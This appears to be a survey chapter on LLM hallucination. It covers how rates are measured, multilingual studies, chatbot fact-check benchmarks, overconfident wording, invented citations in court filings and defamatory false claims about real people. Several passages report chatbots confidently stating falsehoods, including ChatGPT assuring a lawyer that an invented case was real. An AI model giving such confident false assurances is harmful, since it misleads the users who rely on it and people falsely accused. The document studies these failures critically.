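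A model can raise its FActScore by writing only a few safe facts. LongWiki, a part of the HalluLens tests that Agnimo and colleagues use, therefore also rewards quantity. It combines precision, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, with recall@K, the number of supported claims divided by a target K:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

If the target is 32 supported claims, an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.56, for a combined score of 0.69. A longer answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.94, for a combined score of 0.83. The longer answer scores higher even though it contains ten unsupported claims and the shorter one contains two.

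The share of claims that are false can also be much lower than the share of answers that contain a false claim. If each claim in a 20-claim answer has an independent 2% chance of being false, about 33% of such answers contain at least one false claim, so a developer could accurately report a hallucination rate of either 2% or 33%.

### Rates that developers report

Developers publish hallucination rates for their own models in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini attracted attention because both models did worse than the older o1. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, the hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more correct claims as well as more false ones.

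This explanation can be checked against the card's accuracy figures. If the hallucination rates are shares of all questions, the results per hundred questions are as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Errors over attempts | Errors over non-correct responses | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25% | 30% | 31 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36% | 80% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57% | 75% | −12 |

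For every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI's explanation is therefore accurate, but most of the additional answers were wrong. The smaller o4-mini also attempted more questions than o1 but got fewer right.

These models are now old, and the increase did not continue in OpenAI's next generation. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, reports tests on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search on. A language model checked the factual claims in the responses. The share of claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for o3, and 26% lower for its standard model than for GPT-4o. These are relative reductions in a share of claims, so they can't be applied to o3's 33% on PersonQA to calculate a rate for GPT-5.

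Comparing developers is harder still. The AI Index checked for results from seven leading models on nine tests of safety and responsibility, including SimpleQA. Most of the results were missing, although almost all of the developers reported scores on the main capability tests. Developers may run the safety tests privately, but buyers cannot compare unpublished results.

### What can distort a rate

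The questions in AA-Omniscience are deliberately hard, so a model that gets 40% of them wrong may make far fewer mistakes on questions about well-known facts. Jackson and colleagues caution that their groupings of models by knowledge and reliability may not hold for questions of a different difficulty. The questions were also all in English, and many of the sources were from English-speaking countries.

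Automatic grading introduces errors. The grading instructions for the first version of AA-Omniscience accept "100.2 million" when the reference answer is "100 million", but give only partial credit for "28.1 million" when the answer is "28". They count "1.5" as incorrect for version 1.5.0 of the NumPy library, so an incomplete version number raises the hallucination rate as much as an invented one. Jackson and colleagues chose their grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. They acknowledge that GPT-5's role in writing the questions could favour OpenAI's models. Human reviewers who checked the grader used for GPT-5's system card for OpenAI agreed with it on 75% of claims.

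Models can also learn the answers to a published test during training, a problem called contamination. Jackson and colleagues kept 90% of their original questions private for this reason. At the launch of version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' results on the public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points. This suggests that the public questions are representative. The comparison can't rule out later contamination, because developers may train future models on the public questions.

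Tests without search may overstate the errors of a chatbot that can look things up, but what the model learned in training still matters when it can search. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user asking about MCP (Model Context Protocol). A model that has not learned the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on the wrong pages.

Finally, a model can reach a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer. Argon's 4% is less impressive given its accuracy of under 50%, although a user who mainly wants to avoid false answers might still prefer it to Fable. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy contributes up to 10 points out of 100 and a low hallucination rate up to 5. A model that refused every question would get 5 points, all for its hallucination rate. This is the same total that a model would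 get, from accuracy alone, if it answered every question and got half of them wrong.

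## Hallucination across languages

Like most hallucination tests, AA-Omniscience uses only English questions, but a model's answer can depend on the language of the question. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, Texas. The model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

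Hundreds of millions of people speak Hindi and Bengali, but very little of the web is in either language. *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) reports that English makes up about 46% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, while Hindi makes up 0.18% and Bengali 0.10%. Researchers call a language with little training text low-resource. Several studies find that models hallucinate more in such languages, as one would expect when the training data contains fewer facts written in them, but one of the broadest studies does not.

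Early multilingual work dealt mostly with translation and summarization. HalOmi, a 2023 dataset, contains translations in which people marked hallucinated and omitted content. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that translation models can write grammatical sentences with new or irrelevant meanings, particularly for low-resource languages.

### Three estimates

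Chataigner and colleagues had six models write biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. The models were smaller and larger versions of Llama 3, Qwen2 and Aya-23, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored the biographies with the FActScore method. The table shows the average results when the prompt was in the language of the biography and the reference was the English Wikipedia.

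| Languages | Score (share of facts supported) | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 82 |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Chinese | 69.3% | 73 |
| Medium-resource, such as Persian and Hindi | 61.3% | 59 |
| Low-resource, such as Tamil and Swahili | 47.6% | 34 |

Larger models scored higher within each family. The figures for low-resource languages leave out many failures because the researchers discarded biographies in the wrong language, and the models rarely managed to write in Javanese or Malay.

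*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reached a different result with 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions based on Wikipedia articles in those languages. Eleven open models from the Llama, Aya, EuroLLM, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered them. A separate detector model then checked each answer against the Wikipedia article and marked the tokens it classified as hallucinated.

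Because the detector makes mistakes, they corrected its count for each language:

rate = (P × H) / (R × N) × 100%

Here H is the number of tokens the detector marked and N is the number of tokens in all the answers. P is the detector's precision, the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated. R is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that it marks. Suppose it marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. Then about 600 of the marked tokens are hallucinated. These are three-quarters of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is about 800 and the rate is about 8%.

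Each model's average hallucination rate across the languages was between 7% and 12%. Rates by language ranged from 5.83% in Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, to 16.81% in Hebrew. The rates did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or with the number of articles in its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in languages with more training text, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens, but the share of tokens that were hallucinated was no larger.

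Differences between models were clearer. Models with up to 3 billion parameters hallucinated more overall than those with 7 to 9 billion, although in the Gemma family the larger model hallucinated more. Models that officially support more languages (EuroLLM supports 35) also had higher rates, and Gemma, which officially supports only English, had the lowest. The correlation is strong (r = 0.88), but its p-value of 0.049 implies only about five data points, so one unusual family could account for it.

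Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found that models hallucinated clearly more in Icelandic, a lower-resource language. In their test, MultiWikiQHalluA, a model receives a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in the passage. Five open models answered questions in English, German, Danish and Icelandic, and a small classifier marked the unsupported tokens in their answers. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models.

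| Model and measure | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, share of tokens | 3% | 9% | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, share of answers | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B, share of tokens | 2% | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B, share of answers | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The other three models also had their highest rates in Icelandic. Qwen3-14B hallucinated less in German than two much larger models, so size alone did not determine the results.

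### Why the results differ

Hallucination rates per token and per answer can rank languages in opposite orders. Suppose a model writes ten answers of 200 tokens each in English and ten answers of 20 tokens each in Icelandic. Eight of the English answers and three of the Icelandic ones each contain one four-token false date. English then has the higher rate per answer (80% versus 30%) but the lower rate per token (1.6% versus 6%).

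| | Long English answers | Short Icelandic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated tokens | 8 × 4 = 32 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Rate per token | 32/2,000 = 1.6% | 12/200 = 6% |
| Rate per answer | 8/10 = 80% | 3/10 = 30% |

The biographies show a similar effect. An English biography had 82 facts on average, of which about 28% (23 facts) lacked support. A biography in a low-resource language had 34 facts, of which about 52% (18 facts) lacked support. The low-resource biographies therefore contained slightly fewer unsupported facts, but each fact was almost twice as likely to be unsupported.

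The choice of measure cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Icelandic has the highest rates in MultiWikiQHalluA on both measures. Thoresen and Smart suggest that tokenization may raise these rates, since words in low-resource languages break into more tokens. If every word broke into twice as many tokens, the share of hallucinated tokens would stay the same. The rate per answer could still rise, because an answer counts as hallucinated if even one token is wrongly marked. If a classifier wrongly marks 1% of tokens, independently of one another, it marks at least one token in 18% of correct 20-token answers and in 33% of correct 40-token answers.

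The models also answered different questions in Sindhi and in Hebrew, because Obaid ul Islam and colleagues took each language's questions from its own Wikipedia. They used only articles with at least 2,000 characters and a history of collaborative editing. In a small Wikipedia, such articles may mostly cover well-known subjects, which would make the questions easier. Chataigner and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about the same people in all 19 languages. However, these people were famous enough to have a page in every language, and a disproportionate number were American.

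Reference articles also vary in quality. When Chataigner and colleagues checked biographies against the Wikipedia in the same language instead of the English one, the score for medium-resource languages fell from 61.3% to 47.8%. A true statement counts as unsupported if a thin article leaves it out. But this check also required Mistral to work in languages it may handle poorly, so thin articles probably explain only part of the fall. The check is imperfect even in English, where Wikipedia pages compared with themselves typically scored between 90% and 100%.

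The two newer studies rely on trained detectors, which may work better in some languages than in others. The correction in the 30-language study should remove this bias, but it requires knowing the detector's precision and recall. The researchers paid people to mark hallucinations in only five languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the other 25, including Sindhi and Hebrew, they used test answers into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. The detector was more accurate on these errors than on the ones people had marked. In German, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.5 against GPT-4's labels and 65.0 against the human ones.

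Obaid ul Islam and colleagues reply that the two sets of labels give similar hallucination rates in the five languages, with a correlation of 0.83. This is weaker support than it seems, because both rates start from the same number of marked tokens and would tend to correlate even if the correction were poor. All five languages are also high-resource, whereas the doubt is about the other languages.

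Synthetic errors were also used to train both detectors. For MultiWikiQHalluA, GPT-5-mini altered facts, dates and numbers in correct answers, and the classifier was trained to find the changes. Errors that models make on their own may look different. Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifier may overestimate hallucination, particularly in lower-resource languages. On answers altered in the same way, they report about 90% accuracy for Danish and German, but no figure for Icelandic. In the 30-language study, annotators thought 46.5% of the errors they marked were unlikely to fool a reader.

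Mu-SHROOM, a shared task at the SemEval-2025 workshop, invited research teams to find hallucinated spans in language model output in 14 languages and drew 2,618 submissions from 43 teams. The organisers reported that the amount of hallucination varied by language and that annotators often disagreed when marking the spans. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with GPT-4 more than with one another.

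The studies also count different kinds of hallucination. MultiWikiQHalluA gives the model a passage and measures statements unfaithful to it, while the other two studies test answers from memory. A model that reads Icelandic badly could do poorly with a passage even if it knew the fact. The 30-language detector also learned to mark subjective and unverifiable statements, which made up almost a third of the 5,777 spans annotators marked. A study that counted only contradictions would report a lower rate.

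### Knowing a fact in only one language

Asking for the same short facts in every language avoids many of these problems. Datta and colleagues translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, with about 2,400 to 2,500 questions of each type. They tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest, the Llama model from the Mertzon example, gave the right capital 86% of the time in English, about 74% in German, 44% in Hindi, 37% in Bengali and 31% in Urdu.

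Some of this drop comes from the scoring. Datta and colleagues count every response that does not contain the reference answer as a hallucination, which would include a refusal or an unusual spelling. Their manual checks found this rule correct for more than 95% of English responses and more than 88% of the others. About 90% of the translations were correct. Errors on this scale cannot explain a fall from 86% to 37%. However, the prompt makes invention more likely because it tells the model to write only the answer. The scoring rule also matters in *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a test in English and four Indian languages. On that test, 14 models averaged 0.23 on the main score and 0.385 on one that allowed inexact matches and corrected for language.

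The Llama model had evidently learned from its training data that Mertzon is the capital, so its mistakes in Hindi and Bengali seem to come from failing to use in one language what it learned in another. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025) tested for this failure using subjects that had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. They wrote questions from each article and translated them into the other 11 languages. Eight models struggled with the translated questions, even when they could answer well in the language of the article.

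Names may be one cause. The Hindi spelling of "Irion County" is a different sequence of tokens from the English one, and few Hindi texts are likely to mention the county. To use what it learned from English text when answering in Hindi, the model must connect the two spellings. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this connection by having models translate the names in a fact. Models that translated names well also gave more consistent answers across languages. Adding the subject's English name to prompts in other languages substantially improved both accuracy and consistency. This second result is stronger evidence that names are a cause, because the researchers changed only the prompt.

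Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that the consistency of a model's knowledge across languages varied with language family and script, and traced a bottleneck to a particular layer of the model.

Comparing a single answer from each language can exaggerate a model's inconsistency across languages, since its answers may vary even within one language. To allow for this, *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly put the same factual questions to Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick, with varied wording and ten samples at each of two temperatures. The researchers converted the answers into English and used the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare how often each one appeared in different languages. The distance is zero if a model gives each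 answer equally often in two languages and reaches its maximum if the languages share no answers. They found that the models' factual answers were systematically unstable across languages.

A model can also be consistent by giving the same wrong answer in every language. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore measures consistency only on claims that a model judges correctly in English. If a model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly in English and 60 of those 80 correctly in Bengali, its consistency is 60/80, or 75%.

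Training can improve accuracy without improving consistency. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several post-training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Supervised training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training set, but not the highest consistency. Another method improved consistency most, but its gains did not carry over to questions that models answered in their own words.

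### Detecting hallucinations in other languages

Datta and colleagues also trained a small network to predict a model's errors from its activations at the first token of each answer, and tested it in languages where the model recalls fewer facts. On questions about capitals, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was about 51 percentage points less accurate in Bengali than in English, but the network's AUROC changed by only about one point. The model's activations therefore seem to carry some information about its uncertainty even in a language in which it usually answers wrongly.

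Datta and colleagues suggest that detection degrades less because it is easier. The detector chooses between two labels, whereas the model has to choose each token from a large vocabulary. For the same Mistral model, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, rose from 0.325 in English to 1.762 in Urdu.

The detector needs examples from the language it will be used in. Datta and colleagues trained a version that uses attention scores. When they trained it only on English, its average AUROC on capitals was 80 in English but about 56 in Bengali and 52 in Urdu; guessing would give 50. Training on all five languages together raised the Bengali score to 71 and the Urdu score to 67. Labelled examples are scarce in many low-resource languages, so a detector tested only in English could fail in those languages without anyone noticing.

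Other results support this concern. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which also uses a model's internal states, scored 98.4% in English and 96.2% in French on one test with Mistral 7B, but did worst in Amharic. *Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' own ability to identify hallucinations. The models did best in English and worst in Hindi, and they found errors more easily in answers to questions than in summaries of dialogues.

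### When documents in two languages disagree

If a model knows a fact only in English, retrieval could help by supplying a document that contains it. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how the language of the question affects the use of such documents. The eight models tested included GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are much newer than those in most multilingual studies. Every question came with documents, so the experiment does not measure how often these models invent facts from memory.

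Ki and colleagues looked for facts that editors had added to Wikipedia in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali but that were missing from the English article. They gave a model both articles and a question about the fact in one of the two languages. For each model, they kept only facts dated after its knowledge cutoff and questions it answered wrongly in both languages without the articles. A correct answer was therefore likely to come from the non-English article.

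When the English article lacked the fact, the language of the question made little or no difference to the closed-source models, which in Ki and colleagues' study include GPT-5.5. But three open models with 8 billion parameters each gave the right answer more often when the question was in the language of the article that contained the fact, by 12.1 percentage points for Qwen 3, 15.9 for Llama 3.1 and 18.2 for Aya Expanse. Aya had the largest gap even though its developers had trained it specifically for multilingual tasks.

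In a second version, Ki and colleagues altered the English article so that it contradicted the other one, for instance by changing a date or a name. The models then tended to follow the article in the language of the question. The same question could get one date in Korean and another in English, even though the model had the same two articles each time. Each answer matches one of the articles, so a test that checked it against that article would find no hallucination. Ki and colleagues argue that a model should tell the user about a conflict it cannot resolve. Fine-tuning reduced the difference between the two languages by up to 61.5%.

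## False statements presented as fact

Chatbot users usually see a single answer, without its token probabilities or a second sample that might have disagreed with it, so they have to judge the answer largely by how it reads. This is unreliable because models often write without hesitation even when they are likely to be wrong. For example, when Claude made up a fund to explain the letters PGGB, it added that the fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, a detail it might also have given for a real fund.

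### Ten weeks of the same questions

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) describes a test of how chatbots handle questions that people in Britain might ask. From mid-July 2026, the fact-checking charity put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks, or about 7,700 answers if none were missed. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

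The charity's staff marked responses by hand against benchmark answers. They checked whether the claims were accurate and current, whether the chatbot cited good sources and admitted uncertainty, and whether it gave the same answer over time. On civic questions, they also checked for balance.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic questions, but some answers were plainly wrong. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, describes several of the errors.

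| Subject | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's prime minister | Keir Starmer (DeepSeek, 15 September) | Andy Burnham, who took over in July |
| England's last major football trophy | 2022 (several chatbots, on some days) | 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship |
| Weekly payment to asylum seekers | £8.86 (Gemini and Claude, in some answers) | £9.95, the rate since June 2025 |
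| Small-boat arrivals, January to June 2026 | 12,210 (Gemini, 4 August) | A lower figure, because 12,210 includes 1 August |

The first three wrong answers were once true. England's women also won the European Championship in 2022, and £8.86 was the correct payment until the government raised it. These answers are outdated, like the claim that Tokyo hosted the latest Olympics, rather than invented, like a made-up birthday.

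An outdated answer still misleads anyone who relies on it, but it is easier to fix, because a chatbot with an old payment rate can look up the current one. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, wants AI companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change.

Gemini's figure for small boat arrivals had a different cause. Full Fact found that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals recorded in July from the 14,526 recorded up to 1 August to get 12,210. Both starting numbers were real, but the second included arrivals on 1 August, so the result covered six months and a day, and Gemini wrongly treated it as the total for January to June. A search alone would not have prevented this, since Gemini already had recent data. The answer was also hard to check, because a reader would not expect to find 12,210 in the official statistics as the half-year total.

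Several chatbots also described rules from one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them. Voters need photo ID for council elections in England, for instance, but not for elections to the Scottish Parliament. A chatbot that answers "yes, you need ID" is stating a real, current rule but leaving out which elections it applies to.

The football answers show why asking a question once is a poor test. The same chatbot could answer 2025 one day and 2022 another, perhaps because it sampled different tokens or searched the web only some of the time. A user who got a wrong answer would have had no sign that it was wrong. Morris sees this as the main problem. According to TRT Haber, he says an answer has the same confident tone whether it is right, out of date or about something that has not happened yet.

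Chatbots made the same kind of error in a BBC study from February 2025, well before this test. ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as prime minister and Copilot named Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister after both had left office. Tech.co's *Study* reports that BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers, and factual errors in 19% of those that cited BBC content. The BBC asked about news, while Full Fact asked about a wider mix of subjects, so comparing the two tests does not show whether chatbots have improved.

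A separate trial had less favourable results than the benchmark. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online, including claims about wars and the royal family, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published a correction. Models can learn from the many published corrections of long-standing myths about asylum or voting during training. A fake image from last week may have only one correction, and the chatbot has to find it and give it more weight than the posts that spread the image.

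### What confident wording is worth

Models often overstate their confidence, which makes it harder for readers to decide how far to trust an answer. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked several models, including GPT-4, to rate their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Most of the ratings fell between 80 and 100, and the models were generally overconfident. They may have been imitating people, who also tend to choose high, round numbers. Newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested with stated penalties for wrong answers were also overconfident, judging by how often they answered.

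The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models on more than 22,000 prompts about public services and found that they seldom admitted to not knowing an answer. The quality of the answers varied widely, with a long tail of poor ones. Giving the models examples to follow, a common way to improve their output, made their answers shorter but less accurate, with more information that the government's website did not support.

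In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, measured by its token probabilities. An uncertain answer might begin "I am not sure, but". Readers then estimated the model's accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities therefore contained at least some of the information readers needed, which the model's usual wording left out.

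Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the share was nearly 52%. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* quotes the company's claim that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden errors.

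Length may explain this better than style, since longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. Forum AI also graded the answers with its own AI model, and an Anthropic spokesperson responded by asking to see the underlying data. The finding is a good reason not to treat citations as proof of accuracy, but it is weak evidence that a polished style makes errors more likely.

### What readers do with a wrong answer

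A false statement does harm only if someone acts on it. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance, which they think researchers often confuse. Scepticism is recognising that a response is wrong or needs checking, verification is checking it against one or more sources, and reliance is using it to make a decision. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway because checking takes too long.

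In an experiment, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people talk to a fake health assistant without telling them that some of its information was false. One of its false claims was that ginger could treat cancer better than chemotherapy, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*. Some participants used a version that made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while others used one that gave instant, impersonal replies.

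People trusted the chatty version more, even when its statements were absurd. Liao and Sundar think this is because conversation weakens what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement. In Sundar's view, a reply to a person's exact question also seems tailored to them (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

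Some participants also had a button for checking the assistant's claims. Having the button made almost no difference, but people who used it trusted the assistant less and found its information less credible. They may already have had doubts before checking, so their lower trust may not be due entirely to what they read. When participants were free to choose, half did not use the button, even though it was an easy way to check medical advice from an unfamiliar chatbot.

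In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave participants a difficult quiz and found that they were less likely to accept a chatbot's hallucinations when it was polite. This seems to contradict the experiment on chattiness, but a chatbot can be polite without making small talk. People also doubt answers more easily in a quiz, where everyone knows that some are wrong, than in a conversation with a health assistant. Two experiments are too few to settle which features of style matter.

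In everyday use, wrong advice from a chatbot may cost people money. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that Copilot wrongly told users they were always entitled to a full refund when a flight was cancelled or delayed. A traveller who believed this might have given up a seat and then received no refund. Meta's chatbot got both the amount of compensation and the qualifying delay wrong. ChatGPT said that travel insurance was compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, although the law requires it only for people travelling on a visa. This error was less harmful, because a traveller who believed it would only have bought insurance. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* notes that people tend to follow bad advice from automated systems, either because they miss the signs of an error or because they trust the system over their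 own judgement.

### Invented references and quotations

References are easy for a model to invent because they follow a strict format. They are also fairly easy to check, so researchers can measure invented references better than other false statements.

In a study published in November 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews about mental disorders and looked up all 176 references. They distinguished references to papers that do not exist from references that gave wrong details for real papers.

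| Result | References | Share of all 176 |
|---|---|---|
| No such paper | 35 | 20% |
| Real paper, wrong details | 64 | 36% |
| Real paper, correct details | 77 | 44% |

In references to real papers, the most common wrong detail was the DOI, a code that links to a paper online. A reader can usually still find such a paper by its title, and the claim it supports may be sound, but an invented paper gives a claim no support. If wrong details and invented papers both count as hallucinated references, the rate is 56%, nearly three times the rate for invented papers alone.

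GPT-4o also invented references more often on less familiar subjects. About 6% of its references on major depression were to papers that do not exist, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. This fits the pattern of models making more errors about rarer facts, since researchers have written far more about depression than about the other two disorders.

Few of these inventions seem to reach print. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* reports that a team from the United States and Finland examined the references in half a million papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. The team found more than 1,100 suspected fakes, and the share rose over the period. If each fake was in a different paper, about one paper in 450 would contain one. Authors remove some fakes before submitting a paper, and many publishers now use software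 to find them. The published total is therefore a poor measure of how often chatbots invent references, but it shows that some get past both authors and editors.

Chatbots also invent quotations. Petra De Sutter, the rector of Ghent University, used three quotations made up by a chatbot, including one she attributed to Einstein, in her speech at the opening of the academic year in 2025. The audience had no particular reason to doubt them, since quotations carry more authority in a rector's speech than in a chatbot's reply. The following January, she gave up an honorary doctorate from the University of Amsterdam, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Speech Erasmus-bestuurder 100% AI, volgens detector. Ook Utrecht laat de chatbot meeschrijven*.

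### Court filings

In the best-known case, lawyers for Roberto Mata filed a brief in March 2023 that cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Mata was suing the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca had asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late, and his lawyers cited the decisions to oppose that request. One of the invented decisions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which neither Avianca's lawyers nor the judge could find.

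Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, also had some doubts, so he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case was real and could be found in the standard legal databases. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, he was sceptical and tried to verify the answer, but he used the source he was trying to check. With the earlier conversation still in its context, the model was likely to keep presenting the case as real.

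When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges ChatGPT had named as authors of the false opinions. He objected less to the use of ChatGPT than to the lawyers' standing by the cases when the court questioned them. He also dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

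Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that false statements from chatbots are neither rare nor anomalous, because chatbots work by predicting text. Later court cases support this. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving hallucinated material, mostly false citations. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions. Many involve people who represented themselves and may not have known how to look up a case.

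The size of the database shows that the problem continued after the publicity about Mata's lawyers. The database can't be used to calculate how often legal research with a chatbot goes wrong, because nobody knows how many filings rely on one. For example, lawyers might use chatbots for 10,000 filings in one year, with courts finding false citations in 100 of them, and for 100,000 filings the next year, with courts finding false citations in 500. The number of cases would grow fivefold while the rate fell from 1% to 0.5%.

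The count also depends on someone noticing the error. Courts are unusually good at this because each side has a reason to check the other's citations, and a judge may check both. Even so, the database includes only cases in which a judge mentioned the problem in a decision, so it misses briefs that a lawyer quietly withdraws or that no one checks. A rise in decisions may therefore mean that lawyers are making more mistakes, or that judges have learned to look for them. Comparisons between professions are also unreliable, because a private business report may never reach a reader who has a reason to check its citations.

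### False accusations against real people

A model can also generate false statements about people who have never used it. In 2023, the Australian mayor Brian Hood learned that ChatGPT was producing answers that said he had gone to prison for bribery. He had in fact reported the bribery, which took place at a company connected with Australia's central bank, and had never been charged with a crime. The training text presumably linked his name with the scandal, and the model misstated his role. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but later dropped the matter.

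Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The real lawsuit did not mention him. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, since ChatGPT had warned of its limits and the journalist soon established that the accusation was false. The court also found that Walters had shown no harm to his reputation.

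This reasoning relies heavily on readers to check what they are told. The journalist could compare the summary with the real lawsuit, and he did not publish the accusation. An employer who looked up a job applicant might have nothing to compare the answer with, and the health experiment found that many people do not check even when they can. A general warning also applies equally to every answer, so it does not help readers find the false ones.

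A false statement about a person can breach European data protection law even if no reader believed it. In March 2025, the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. It had invented the crime but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which could make the rest of the story more believable to anyone who knew him.

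The complaint relies on the rule that organisations must keep personal data accurate. That rule is difficult to apply to a language model, because the model has no entry for the man that OpenAI could correct. ChatGPT stopped giving the story once it began to search the web for people's names, but noyb argues that the false information may still be in the model.

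## Invented facts in role-played characters and simulated people

An assistant asked about the programming language Python should give the facts it learned in training. A model playing Marcus Aurelius, who ruled Rome from 161 to 180, should not, because Python first appeared in 1991. A character's knowledge boundary separates what it could know from what it could not. A true statement outside that boundary can therefore be a hallucination, and a false statement can be correct if the character would have believed it.

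### Four replies from a Roman emperor

Suppose a user asks the emperor, "What is the Python language?" A model might give any of these replies.

| Reply | True of the world? | Right for the character? |
|---|---|---|
| "Guido van Rossum released it in 1991." | Yes | No. The emperor could not know this. |
| "I have never heard of it." | Makes no claim about Python | Yes |
| "There is no such language. Python was the serpent that Apollo killed at Delphi." | No, because the language exists | Yes. An educated Roman knew the myth and had no reason to believe in the language. |
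| "A tribe beyond the Danube speaks it, and so do my interpreters." | No | No. Nothing in the record of his life supports it. |

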